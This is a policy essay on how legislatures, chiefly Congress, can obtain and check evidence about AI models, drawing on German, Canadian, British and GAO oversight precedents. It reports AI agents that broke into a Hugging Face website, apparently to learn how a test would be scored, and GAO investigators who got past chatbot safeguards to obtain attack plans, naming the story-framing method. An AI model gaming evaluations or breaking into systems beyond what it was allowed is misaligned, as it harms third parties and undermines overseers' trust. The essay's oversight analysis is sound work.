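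Raskin and Garcia's letter to Trump, dated 28 October, sought information from a White House that did not have to reply. *Time* magazine had reported that, a month before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Trump asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, how Venezuelans would react to the capture. According to MeriTalk, the two Democrats asked whether the White House kept records of such conversations, whether chatbot companies could retain or train on what officials typed, and what stopped staff from entering classified information. They requested a closed briefing by 11 November.

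They also feared that faulty AI advice had contributed to military errors, and cited a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, according to FedScoop. If a chatbot played a part, its logs would be important evidence. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the White House gave the briefing or answered the questions.

The letter may still prove useful because it relied on an existing duty. Raskin and Garcia argued that the Presidential Records Act obliges the White House to keep officials' questions to chatbots and the answers. The Act makes a president's official records public property and sets rules for releasing them after his term. It does not give two minority members the right to read them now, but if staff have kept the logs, a committee can subpoena them after Democrats take control in January. The letter would also make it harder for the White House to claim that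 nobody realised the logs were records.

### What Congress would receive under the new bills

Three broad AI safety bills were competing for attention at the end of 2026. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A discussion draft followed. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

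Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. For a legislator, the main difference is who would hold the evidence.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Record a committee could request |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The government's own test results |
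| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licensing decision for each model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Assessment reports sent to the regulator |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would put the most evidence in government files, where a committee could invoke the 1970s rulings against trade secrecy. That would help only if the administration cooperated, since a president could claim executive privilege over the evaluators' advice. Under the other two bills, private organisations would probably hold much of the raw data. A committee could subpoena these organisations, which might resist less than a developer with a product to defend.

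Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, the regulator would have to make a decision on each model before release, so legislators could compare a list of decisions with the models on sale. Under the current review, Congress cannot be sure how many models the government has looked at.

The FRONTIER Act is more specific about whose work gets checked. The July version defines a "very large" developer as one that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. An independent organisation would assess whether such a company's safeguards and governance were adequate. Smaller developers, down to $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, would face only a yearly audit of whether they had complied with their own frameworks. A committee reading a favourable report would need to check whether the company had passed the adequacy assessment or only the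 compliance audit.

Timing could matter more than any of this. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of the new evidence would not begin to appear until September 2028. Moran's narrower bill might be quicker to implement, since the department would need a list of covered models and a secure way to receive reports, but not a team of evaluators.

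Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would require outside evaluators to report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The law firm notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has done that much harm. A court case could give legislators an unusually thorough account of a dispute because both sides would have to present evidence, though a judge might seal the most sensitive parts.

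The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills are less ambitious but more precise about what Congress itself would receive. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the director of national intelligence would have 180 days to report to the intelligence committees on how the agencies use AI to help choose targets for lethal strikes. The report would have to identify the tools, how much autonomy each one has, and whether a person must check the output before anyone sends it on. It would also have to explain how agencies tell their staff about a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends. These requirements would be hard to meet with a vague assurance that humans remained in charge.

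The bill is weaker on company information. The NSA would have to report to the committees on its threat-sharing pilot at least 90 days before the pilot ended. Since the agency would have 180 days to start the three-year pilot, the committees might wait more than three years after enactment for the report. The report would cover whether the pilot had worked and who had joined, but would not have to list what the companies had disclosed. Another provision would make the intelligence agencies set up a process to track security breaches of their own AI systems, but it does not require a report to Congress.

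The House intelligence committee's version would forbid agencies to hide financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov. The committee proposed the ban after a case that raised concerns about how agencies handled their money. The president already has a duty to keep the committees informed, so the proposal suggests that a broad duty is not always enough.

### Are duties better than requests?

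The strongest evidence for reporting duties is how long companies can stay silent without them. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website, but had "kept it under wraps" (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Until then, legislators could have asked about the hijacking only if someone who knew had tipped them off. Moran's seven-day deadline would probably have forced OpenAI to report it sooner, if the law covered the model.

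A duty to report a discovery depends on somebody recognising what they have found. OpenAI noticed its agents misbehaving in late May but connected them to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July. A seven-day deadline that ran from noticing the behaviour would have fallen in early June, a month before the break-in. One that ran from understanding the behaviour would have fallen on 27 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. The law should start the reporting period when any employee observes the listed behaviour, even though this would produce some false alarms.

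Developers cannot report behaviour that they fail to detect, and this problem may get worse. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand their reasons for acting.

Companies may also stay silent deliberately. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business, the fine for hiding it is $10 million, and the chance of getting caught is one in five (all invented figures). If caught, the company loses $60 million in business and fines, so hiding the incident costs $12 million on average, against $50 million for reporting it. For reporting to be cheaper, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, or the chance of getting caught would have to exceed five in six.

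According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A $10 million fine would be less than 0.001% of that. The power to suspend a model is a more serious threat. The original FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But a government would be very unlikely to use that power against a company for filing a report two weeks late.

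Raising the chance of detection may work better, and employees are most likely to know about a hidden incident. The original FRONTIER Act lets members of the public, including employees, submit incident reports confidentially. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the bill dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could lose her job after making a report. Hashim and Irwin reported that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, one of whom accused the company of punishing concern about safety. That is only one employee's account, but people deciding whether to report an incident will have noticed it. According to Tam, Connecticut has taken a narrower approach than California, based on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protections.

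Defenders of voluntary channels argue that people share more when lawyers are not checking every word for liability. A company that owes a formal report may disclose only what the law requires. In the best recent example supporting their case, AI companies reportedly warned the government in private about their progress on encryption-breaking mathematics. Nothing had gone wrong, so a law that covered only harmful incidents would not have required the warning.

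The companies' candour helped officials but not legislators, who apparently didn't hear about the discovery for months. A reporting duty like Moran's, which is triggered by dangerous abilities, might have covered the discovery and required the companies to tell Congress within days. The companies might then have been less forthcoming, but they also had their own reasons to warn the government, since the encryption protected them too.

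Schiff and other sponsors of a July 2026 bill on sharing information about threats to AI systems modelled it on a 2015 law that set up voluntary exchanges of information about cyber threats between companies and the government. They claim that the law was successful for a decade (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026)). According to the Congressional Research Service, it expired on 30 January 2026, and in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it. Voluntary exchanges can evidently depend on legislation too, and Congress can let them lapse.

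The precedent supports voluntary sharing of information that a company has little reason to hide. A company that warns others about a foreign hacker is usually a victim or a bystander, but a company whose own AI agent has broken into a hospital is a potential defendant. It may still explain the causes more freely in private, but legislators should not rely on it to volunteer that the incident happened, when it happened or who the victim was.

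Reporting duties and voluntary disclosure work best together. Legislators can learn from a required report that an incident happened, then use letters or interviews to explore why. Casar needed 23 questions partly because OpenAI had never had to provide a standard set of facts. If he had already had those facts, he could have concentrated on who ignored the warnings.

The president, who prefers the industry to regulate itself, could veto any new federal reporting duty. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Based on the election results that Lau and colleagues give, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override. Wiblin sees signs that compulsory incident reporting to Congress might attract that much support,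 though he is less confident of this than of the votes for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Sponsors could also attach the duty to a bill that the president needs to sign.

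## Readers, auditors and testers who act for the legislature

Even under a strict reporting duty, much of the evidence about an AI model would remain in files that legislators cannot open or would not understand. A legislature can instead rely on other people to examine the evidence. A retired judge might read secret papers, an auditor might test a product, or outside researchers might study a company's logs. Legislators then learn only what these examiners tell them, so they need to know who chose the examiners and what limits they worked under.

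| Arrangement | Who chooses the readers | What they see | What they may report | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German expert on NSA search terms, 2015 | The committee's majority proposes and the government hires | Lists of rejected search terms | A classified report to the committee and a public one | The government, on what becomes public |
| Canadian document panels | The parties that join the agreement | The uncensored papers | Members say what matters, and former judges settle what to release | Nobody, once the judges decide |
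| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Agency papers, unless a minister withholds them | A report to Parliament | The prime minister, who can remove passages |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | GAO assigns its own staff | Most agency records, and any product on sale | Reports to Congress, usually public | Nobody on the conclusions, though agencies decide what is classified |
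| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI gives them access | Data from OpenAI, for six days | Their own public reports | OpenAI, on confidential details |
| Government evaluators under the proposed SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Department | Models inside the companies | Results to the regulator | Presumably the department's political leaders |

### Germany's reader of the NSA lists

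Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted satellite communications at Bad Aibling and searched some of them for the NSA. The NSA supplied the search terms, called selectors, which included telephone numbers and email addresses. The BND was supposed to filter out selectors that targeted Germans or broke the two agencies' agreement, and it kept lists of those it rejected. In February 2015 a committee of inquiry of the Bundestag, the German parliament, demanded evidence, including these lists.

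The German government refused to hand over the NSA target list without American consent. It proposed that one trusted person read the list and answer the committee's questions "without disclosing concrete content from the list", as DW reported. The job went to Kurt Graulich, a former judge of Germany's highest administrative court, according to The Local's *Former judge to see NSA target list* (2015).

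Graulich denied that the government had imposed him on the committee. He pointed out in an interview with Will (2016) in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND* that the committee's majority had proposed him and that the opposition had offered no rival candidate. But the majority came from the governing parties, so the government's allies had picked the person who would check its papers. Opposition members attended the first of his weekly working meetings and boycotted the rest.

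His contract promised him independence in his timetable, methods and conclusions, but his report, which the Bundestag published, describes how much he depended on the agency he was examining. He spent almost four months in five rooms of the BND's Berlin building. A BND lawyer answered his questions, a BND engineer helped him with the technology for much of that time, and he met officials from the chancellery every week. His account of how the system worked is based on what the BND told him.

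Graulich told Will that only intelligence services understand this kind of interception and that nobody had suggested any other experts. He had a point, and a committee looking for someone to read an AI company's files would face the same shortage of independent experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to.

He examined nearly 40,000 rejected selectors and concluded that the NSA had seriously breached the agreement. Of the internet selectors, 22,024 targeted government bodies in EU countries and 4,971 targeted people or organisations in Germany whom the German constitution protects. Each target typically had 10 to 25 selectors, so those 4,971 selectors probably covered between 200 and 500 targets in Germany.

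The bigger weakness was that Graulich did not examine the selectors that the BND had accepted. The NSA had sent the BND millions of selectors, The Local reported, but he saw only lists of those that the BND had rejected. He also did not check whether the BND had used rejected selectors for its own purposes, because that was outside his instructions. When Will asked what sense this made, he told her to ask the committee, which had requested only those lists. Similarly, an expert who read only the NSA's reports on AI models that had crossed its threshold could never find a dangerous model that the agency had wrongly passed.

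The committee also learned less than the government did. Graulich wrote separate versions of his report for the government, the committee and the public. The government's version had 460 pages and the public one 262. He told Will that only the government's version contained his detailed analysis of the selectors, so the committee's classified version evidently left it out. He gave the chancellery an oral first report on 13 August, and the committee questioned him on 5 November. His evidence fills more than 100 pages of the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 69. Sitzung* (2015). Questioning him was probably the members' best available check, but they could not compare his answers with the lists.

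### The 2016 ruling

Two opposition parties, the Greens and Die Linke, sued the government for the lists. In its *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court agreed with them on several important points. The committee's right to evidence covered the lists in principle, and a confidentiality agreement with another country could not by itself restrict that constitutional right. Graulich's report did not satisfy the right, because he was not acting as an arm of the committee. The government also could not treat parliament as an outsider when both had effective safeguards against leaks.

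The opposition still lost. Intelligence agencies observe a "third party rule", under which whoever supplies information decides who else may see it. The United States considered the committee a third party and refused consent. The German government feared that the Americans would share less intelligence if it handed over the lists anyway, and the judges found this fear reasonable. They also gave weight to what the committee had already received, including Graulich's report. They considered the names of particular targets mainly of general political interest and not essential to oversight.

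This reasoning is awkward for any committee that accepts an appointed reader. Graulich's report helped the government defeat the committee's right to the lists, even though it did not fulfil that right. A committee could state in writing that it accepts a reader's help without giving up its claim to the originals, but a court might still count the report against it.

Before the ruling, Peters (2015), in *Der Sonderermittler zum NSA-Untersuchungsausschuss*, argued that a person whom the government appoints and who cannot speak freely to the committee cannot do parliament's work. She also worried that the government's argument would let a foreign country decide what a parliament could investigate. She wanted somebody to ask whether the Americans had really made a threat, whether it was credible given that they also benefited from the cooperation, and whether carrying it out would endanger Germany.

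According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016), even a temporary reduction in intelligence sharing would probably have caused an intolerable security gap. This reasoning makes it very easy for a government to win such cases, because almost any ally can threaten a temporary reduction. *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* (von Achenbach and Nešković 2016) has a headline accusing the court of dwarfing parliament. The criticism is a little harsh, since the court also required the government to explain its refusal in detail and to try to get American consent.

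AI testing could easily produce a similar dispute. If the UK's AI Security Institute tested a model with classified help from the NSA, the British Parliament's access to the results might depend on the US government's consent.

The litigation also showed that people charged with oversight may lack standing to sue. The court dismissed the claim by the committee's own opposition members because they did not represent a quarter of the Bundestag, but it allowed the parliamentary parties to sue on the Bundestag's behalf. The same court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, had ruled a few weeks earlier in its *Beschluss des Zweiten Senats vom 20. September 2016* (2016) that the G 10 Commission, which oversees communications surveillance, could not bring such a case at all, because it was not a supreme federal organ and had no rights of its own under the constitution or those organs' rules of procedure.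 A legislature that creates a specialist body to oversee AI tests should therefore give it an explicit right to go to court.

### Canadian judges and British ministers

Canada's House of Commons has twice arranged for members to read secret papers while former judges decided what to release. The first dispute concerned prisoners whom Canadian troops had handed over to the Afghan authorities and who were allegedly at risk of torture. The government refused to give the House uncensored documents. After the Speaker ruled that the House could order the government to produce them, the government and two opposition parties reached an agreement. A few members from each party promised secrecy and read the papers, and a panel of former judges decided how to disclose the relevant parts.

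The second dispute was about papers on two scientists who had lost their jobs at a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government first offered the papers to a committee of security-cleared parliamentarians that reports to the prime minister. The opposition objected that the prime minister appointed that committee's members and could edit its reports. The parties eventually agreed on an arrangement much like the one used in the first dispute, and the government released most of the papers. The members who had read them thought many of the original deletions had protected officials from embarrassment.

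Canada's arrangement is better than Germany's because opposition politicians read the originals themselves and the government could not overrule the judges. However, it needs the parties to cooperate. The New Democrats refused to join the Afghan agreement because they thought it let the government withhold too much, and that review stopped after an election with most of the papers still unpublished. Setting up the Winnipeg panel took well over a year, so a panel for AI tests would have to be in place before a dispute began.

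The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee is permanent, so it avoids this delay. Its members come from both Houses of Parliament, and they can read highly classified papers and question the heads of the intelligence agencies. But the prime minister nominates the members, and a minister can stop an agency from giving them sensitive information. The prime minister can also remove passages from the committee's reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work.

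British law requires a published report to disclose whether the prime minister has removed anything, so readers at least know when material is missing. The prime minister can still delay publication. The committee's report on Russia remained unpublished during the 2019 general election because he had not cleared it. The committee may also have little claim to AI test results, because the AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian department.

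### What Congress's auditor can see

GAO's staff work for Congress, so the executive branch does not choose them or edit their conclusions. Members of the minority can also use the office. Hassan requested the covert chatbot test as the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee, according to MeriTalk (2026). In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to GAO asking it to look into terrorists' use of AI, including systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little human help.

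GAO has a statutory right to most agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them. The main exception, which matters a great deal for AI, is that GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The White House can also block some other lawsuits by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work. The National Security Council refused to show GAO any of the first President Bush's security directives, which illustrates how little GAO's auditors can do when the White House is determined to withhold records.

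Calling the NSA's model tests "intelligence" would therefore strengthen the intelligence committees' claim to the reports, but GAO might lose its ability to enforce a request for them. GAO's position would be stronger if the NSA called the tests cybersecurity work. Committees could ask the agency to choose one description, then send whoever has the better claim to read the reports.

GAO has no general right to a private company's files. In an earlier assessment of how companies develop generative AI, GAO reported that many developers said they had trained their models on publicly available information. This is useful, but it shows only what companies were willing to tell an auditor. A company that had used improper data would have had good reason to describe its sources in the same general terms.

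### The covert test of four AI platforms

For the report that Hassan requested, GAO avoided the problem by using the products as an ordinary customer would. It released the report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November 2026.

The investigators used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bomb and mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They tested each platform once without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

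All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours, but did not publish their methods. Biometric Update reported that GAO's earlier assessment had described one well-known method, in which a user who cannot get instructions for a bomb asks for a story about someone building one.

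GAO then consulted experts and visited sites to check what it could do safely. It found errors even in plans it judged largely viable. Some roads were in the wrong place on the maps, one plan overlooked high walls, and one proposed date did not match any scheduled event.

The test also showed Congress something of how the companies responded to suspicious customers. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO could probably have settled the question with the companies' own logs, which testers can't see from outside.

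### How good were the companies' objections?

Anthropic's most serious objection was that GAO had not compared its investigators with people using only ordinary internet searches, so it could not measure "uplift", the extra help a user gets from the model. GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Yet its report also claimed that AI cut planning that could have taken weeks or months to hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO may well be right, but it did not test that claim, so a legislator should not quote it as a finding.

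OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own knowledge and outside research. The objection is fair, because the investigators assembled the plans themselves and were presumably more skilled at planning attacks than most criminals. GAO referred OpenAI to the description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack.

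All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI told GAO that it had rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and that the model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The report includes no independent check of these claims. GAO could repeat the covert test fairly easily, and a committee could ask it to do so every year.

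SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, argued that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company moderates differently because they present less risk than free or foreign ones. That is a reason to test free and foreign accounts as well, but it does little to reassure a legislator who is worried about what a paying American user could do.

Anthropic also said that it could not verify the findings. Like legislators in most cases, it had someone else's conclusions without the evidence. GAO had good reason not to publish its prompts, but it could let each company examine its own transcripts in private. It did discuss more than 300 prompts with one company, whose representatives said that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third had been refused, and the rest had been redirected to something safer.

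### What four tests can show

Even in a sample as small as GAO's, one success is enough to prove that a platform can give dangerous help, but so small a sample is little use for estimating how often the platform would do so.

Even a platform that would give way to only one determined investigator in ten would fail a single test 10 per cent of the time. The four results together are more informative if all four platforms have the same chance *p* of giving way, although there is no particular reason to think they do. On that assumption, the chance of four successes in four tests is *p*⁴, which is below 5 per cent when *p* is less than about 47 per cent. So a legislator could say that such investigators would probably succeed about half the time or more, on average. The figure would not apply to less skilled users.

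Counting answers instead of tests makes the failure rate look much lower. OpenAI judged that three of the ChatGPT responses fell short of its policies. If these were among the 325 it reviewed, the failure rate was under 1 per cent. The company could then truthfully tell a committee that more than 99 per cent of its responses were acceptable, even though GAO would also be right to report that its investigators had got what they wanted. GAO's measure matters more when someone is planning an attack, because that person can keep asking.

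GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products and had no agency to instruct. It also could not explain why the safeguards had failed or determine whether the companies had known. Legislators would need the companies' files to answer those questions.

### Outside researchers at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examine what its agents had done. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test would be scored. A committee would have struggled to work this out from raw logs, even if OpenAI had handed them over.

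But OpenAI controlled the conditions, including the six-day limit. Nothing suggests that the researchers softened their findings, but OpenAI could influence their conclusions by deciding what to show them and for how long.

The researchers' reports were still valuable because they revealed some of the gaps in the evidence, and Senator Hawley cited those gaps when he demanded internal records. An evaluator may help a committee more by describing what it could not see than by giving a confident verdict on partial evidence.

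An evaluator that wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company doesn't pay it, and a paid auditor has a stronger one. The auditors who carry out Illinois's yearly audits and those the White House accord calls for will face this pressure if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

A regulator could reduce the pressure by assigning each developer an auditor from an approved list, setting the fee in advance and making developers change auditors every few years. A new auditor takes months to understand a developer's systems, so a three- or four-year term may be better than a yearly change. The regulator could also require a developer that dismisses an auditor early to explain why, and let the auditor reply.

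### Evaluators who work inside the company

The SAFE AI Act proposes evaluators who work inside a company every day. They could watch tests, talk to the engineers and notice when a planned test is quietly dropped. Outside researchers who arrive after an incident, as METR's did, can only reconstruct what happened.

Graulich's months at the BND suggest the risks of embedding evaluators in a company. They would rely on its staff to explain its systems, eat lunch with them and perhaps hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would a ban on joining a developer soon after inspecting it. But people with these skills can earn far more in industry, and such a ban might deter them from taking a government post.

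Evaluators who are independent of the company would not necessarily be independent of the government. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise for NIST. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said officials had held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too.

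NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive is unconfirmed. But the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the same department, so a committee that relied on them might never learn of their findings.

Government researchers sometimes go directly to legislators. A Department of Homeland Security research centre gave the April 2026 demonstration of jailbroken models that alarmed several House members, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Officials had little to lose by showing what terrorists might do with software made by others, but they may be less eager to show that the government approved a dangerous model. Congress could address this by requiring embedded evaluators to send their conclusions to a committee and their own department at the same time.

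### Can a legislature trust a report it cannot check?

The most obvious remedy is to have both sides appoint the reader jointly. This would have made Graulich's findings harder for the opposition to dismiss and given him a reason to earn its confidence. But each side might veto anyone with strong views or relevant experience until they settled on someone unlikely to challenge either of them. They could avoid this by choosing one reader each, with a former judge to settle disputes about what the readers may disclose.

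Two hostile parties could also spend the whole 30-day review of a frontier model arguing about who the readers should be, so Congress would need a standing list of cleared readers whom both had accepted in advance.

A legislature should define a reader's access by the question the reader has to answer. "Full access" is too vague, since both Graulich and the researchers at OpenAI could be said to have had full access to something. If the question is whether the NSA correctly decides which models are dangerous, the reader needs the reports on models that passed as well as those that failed, the right to interview the testers, and a technical adviser who does not work for the agency. The reader should also publish a list of anything requested but not received, described in general terms if necessary.

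The last remedy is to give readers the right to say publicly that they think the released version of a report is misleading, even if their reasons are secret. The holder would need a chance to check the statement first, because a careless sentence could reveal secret information. It should have only a few days to do this, and a judge rather than the holder should make the final decision.

A right to comment publicly on the deletions may not be enough, because a reader who hopes for more work can choose not to use it. It would be better to require every reader to say publicly whether the deletions are fair, as an outside reviewer of a company's risk report might.

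Even with these remedies, a legislature cannot tell whether an honest, independent reader has missed something. Using two readers can help, even if no legislator sees the file. Suppose reader A finds 12 misleading statements in an agency's summaries, reader B finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. B found 8 of A's 12, or two-thirds. If B found about two-thirds of all the misleading statements, there are about 15 in total. Together, the readers found 14 different statements, so they probably missed about one.

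If only 3 appeared on both lists, B would have found a quarter of A's, which suggests a total of 40. The readers would have found 19 and missed about 21, and the committee would know not to rely on either report. The committee would need only the length of each list and the number of items on both, and an agency could hardly claim that those three numbers were secret.

The calculation assumes that the two readers work separately and that all the misleading statements are about equally hard to spot. If both readers asked the same BND engineer to explain the system, they would tend to make the same mistakes, their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Each reader would need their own technical adviser from outside the agency, and Graulich had none.

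## What a legislator may do after reading a secret

A legislator who learns from a secret report that something is badly wrong usually cannot tell the public. She can question officials in private, alert colleagues, write terms into the secret part of a law, hold up funding or nominees, or try to get the secret released. Nearly all these steps require other people's votes or cooperation.

### Questions behind closed doors

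A closed hearing is the natural first step, because everyone present can discuss the secret. But officials can refuse to answer there too, and hardly anyone will notice. *Classified hearing erupted in frustration as officials refused to say whether Trump* (Perez and Lyngaas, 2026) describes a two-hour hearing of the Senate intelligence committee on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. Officials from the FBI, the NSA and other agencies would not tell senators whether the Trump administration favoured renewing the law, even when Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, pressed them.

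The senators' question did not concern secret information. If the hearing had been public, they would have had a video of officials dodging the question. Instead, the public found out because two people who knew about the hearing talked to CNN. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, then openly criticised the administration for having no position.

Similarly, a senator who has read the results of a classified AI test has to ask about the score in private, but she can ask in public who decides whether a dangerous model stays on sale.

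She can also try to alert colleagues. The intelligence committee can share its papers with other senators, and the whole Senate can meet in secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* (2011), Senate Democrats, then in the minority, forced such a session without notice in November 2005. A secret session could inform all 100 senators of a finding in an afternoon, but they would have to keep it secret.

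### A law that voters cannot read

Every year the intelligence committees write a bill authorising intelligence spending and put most of the details in a classified annex. The U.S. Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 authorises the amounts "specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations", which is part of the annex. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill incorporates this schedule by reference, which gives it "the legal status of public law". If Congress passes the bill, the secret figures will bind the agencies just as the published text does. The annex may also contain explanations and requests from the committee. These are not law unless the Act incorporates them, but agencies have good reason to follow them because the committee will also write next year's bill.

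The public can see very few of the numbers. The administration disclosed a request for $81.9 billion for the main intelligence budget. The bill publicly authorises $568 million for an account that the director of national intelligence manages, plus a secret additional amount. The president and both chambers' appropriations committees receive the schedule, but the bill forbids the president to publish it, with a few exceptions. Any senator may read the annex under the intelligence committee's rules.

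An annex can still help legislators oversee AI. Because the agencies generally need Congress's authorisation to spend money, a line in the schedule could fund a second round of model tests or cut off a programme entirely. The committee can also put terms in the public text. Section 711 of the bill would bar intelligence agencies from using AI models that have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without their consent, unless the agencies add safeguards or the supplier fixes the model. Congress could write a similar clause about models that fail a hacking test, without revealing which models have failed.

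Secret terms are hard to contest. In May 2026 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has served on the committee for more than 25 years, filed two annex amendments about intelligence activities that troubled him. Cotton ruled that Wyden had missed the committee's deadline, and the Republicans defeated his appeal 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that he had filed the amendments five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee ever refusing to consider an amendment to the annex.

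The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3. Wyden and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, voted against it and published a short statement of concern about "the activities themselves and their support in the classified annex". Their voters can learn that the two senators object to something, but not what it is or whether they are right.

### Money and nominees

Legislators can also withhold something the president wants. In June 2026 Democrats refused to extend Section 702 while Bill Pulte, a housing official with little national security experience, was acting director of national intelligence. Wyden blocked a short extension in the Senate on 11 June, and Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the post the same day, according to *US Senate Democrats block temporary extension of controversial surveillance powers* (Guldogan, 2026). The timing suggests the pressure worked, although the law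 still lapsed the next day.

The Democrats' objection was public, which made it easier for them to act together. A senator who holds up a nominee because of a classified test result cannot give her reason in public, so she will find it harder to recruit allies, and the nominee's supporters can accuse her of obstruction. She can slow the nomination by refusing to agree to a quick vote, but a majority can still confirm the nominee.

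Senators may also have fewer nominees to block. The fiscal 2027 bill would end Senate confirmation for several intelligence posts, including the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Wyden objected that these lawyers advise on secret and potentially controversial activities.

### Senator Gravel and the Pentagon Papers

A member of Congress who reveals a secret during legislative work has strong protection from prosecution. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody may question senators or representatives in "any other Place" about what they say in Congress. Its main purpose is to stop the president and the courts from intimidating legislators.

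On the night of 29 June 1971, Mike Gravel, an Alaska Democrat, convened the Senate subcommittee on buildings and grounds, which he chaired. He read at length from the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam, and put all 47 volumes into the public record. He argued that the cost of the war affected the money available for public buildings. A trial judge declined to consider the merits of this argument because courts rarely examine legislators' purposes.

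A grand jury investigating the release of the papers summoned Leonard Rodberg, an aide who had joined Gravel's staff on the day of the meeting. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Gravel could not be questioned or prosecuted over what happened at the meeting. Rodberg had the same protection for anything he did that would have been a protected legislative act if Gravel had done it himself. The justices reasoned that members could not do their work without aides.

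The Court ruled for the government on private publication. Gravel had reportedly arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to print the papers, and five of nine justices held that this had no connection with the legislative process. The grand jury could therefore question Rodberg about it. It could also ask him where Gravel had got the documents, as long as the questions did not touch on legislative acts.

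Under this ruling, a senator could read an AI test report aloud at a hearing without risking prosecution. If she emailed the same report to a journalist or described it on television, she probably could not rely on the Clause. The Clause would not protect an NSA employee who had leaked the report to her.

Members also remain answerable to their own chamber, because the Clause only rules out questioning in "any other Place". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's ethics committee must investigate any unauthorised disclosure of intelligence from the intelligence committee by a senator or employee. The House's ethics committee can also investigate members, and a representative who leaked would have broken the House's secrecy oath. The Constitution lets each chamber punish its members and, by a two-thirds vote, expel one.

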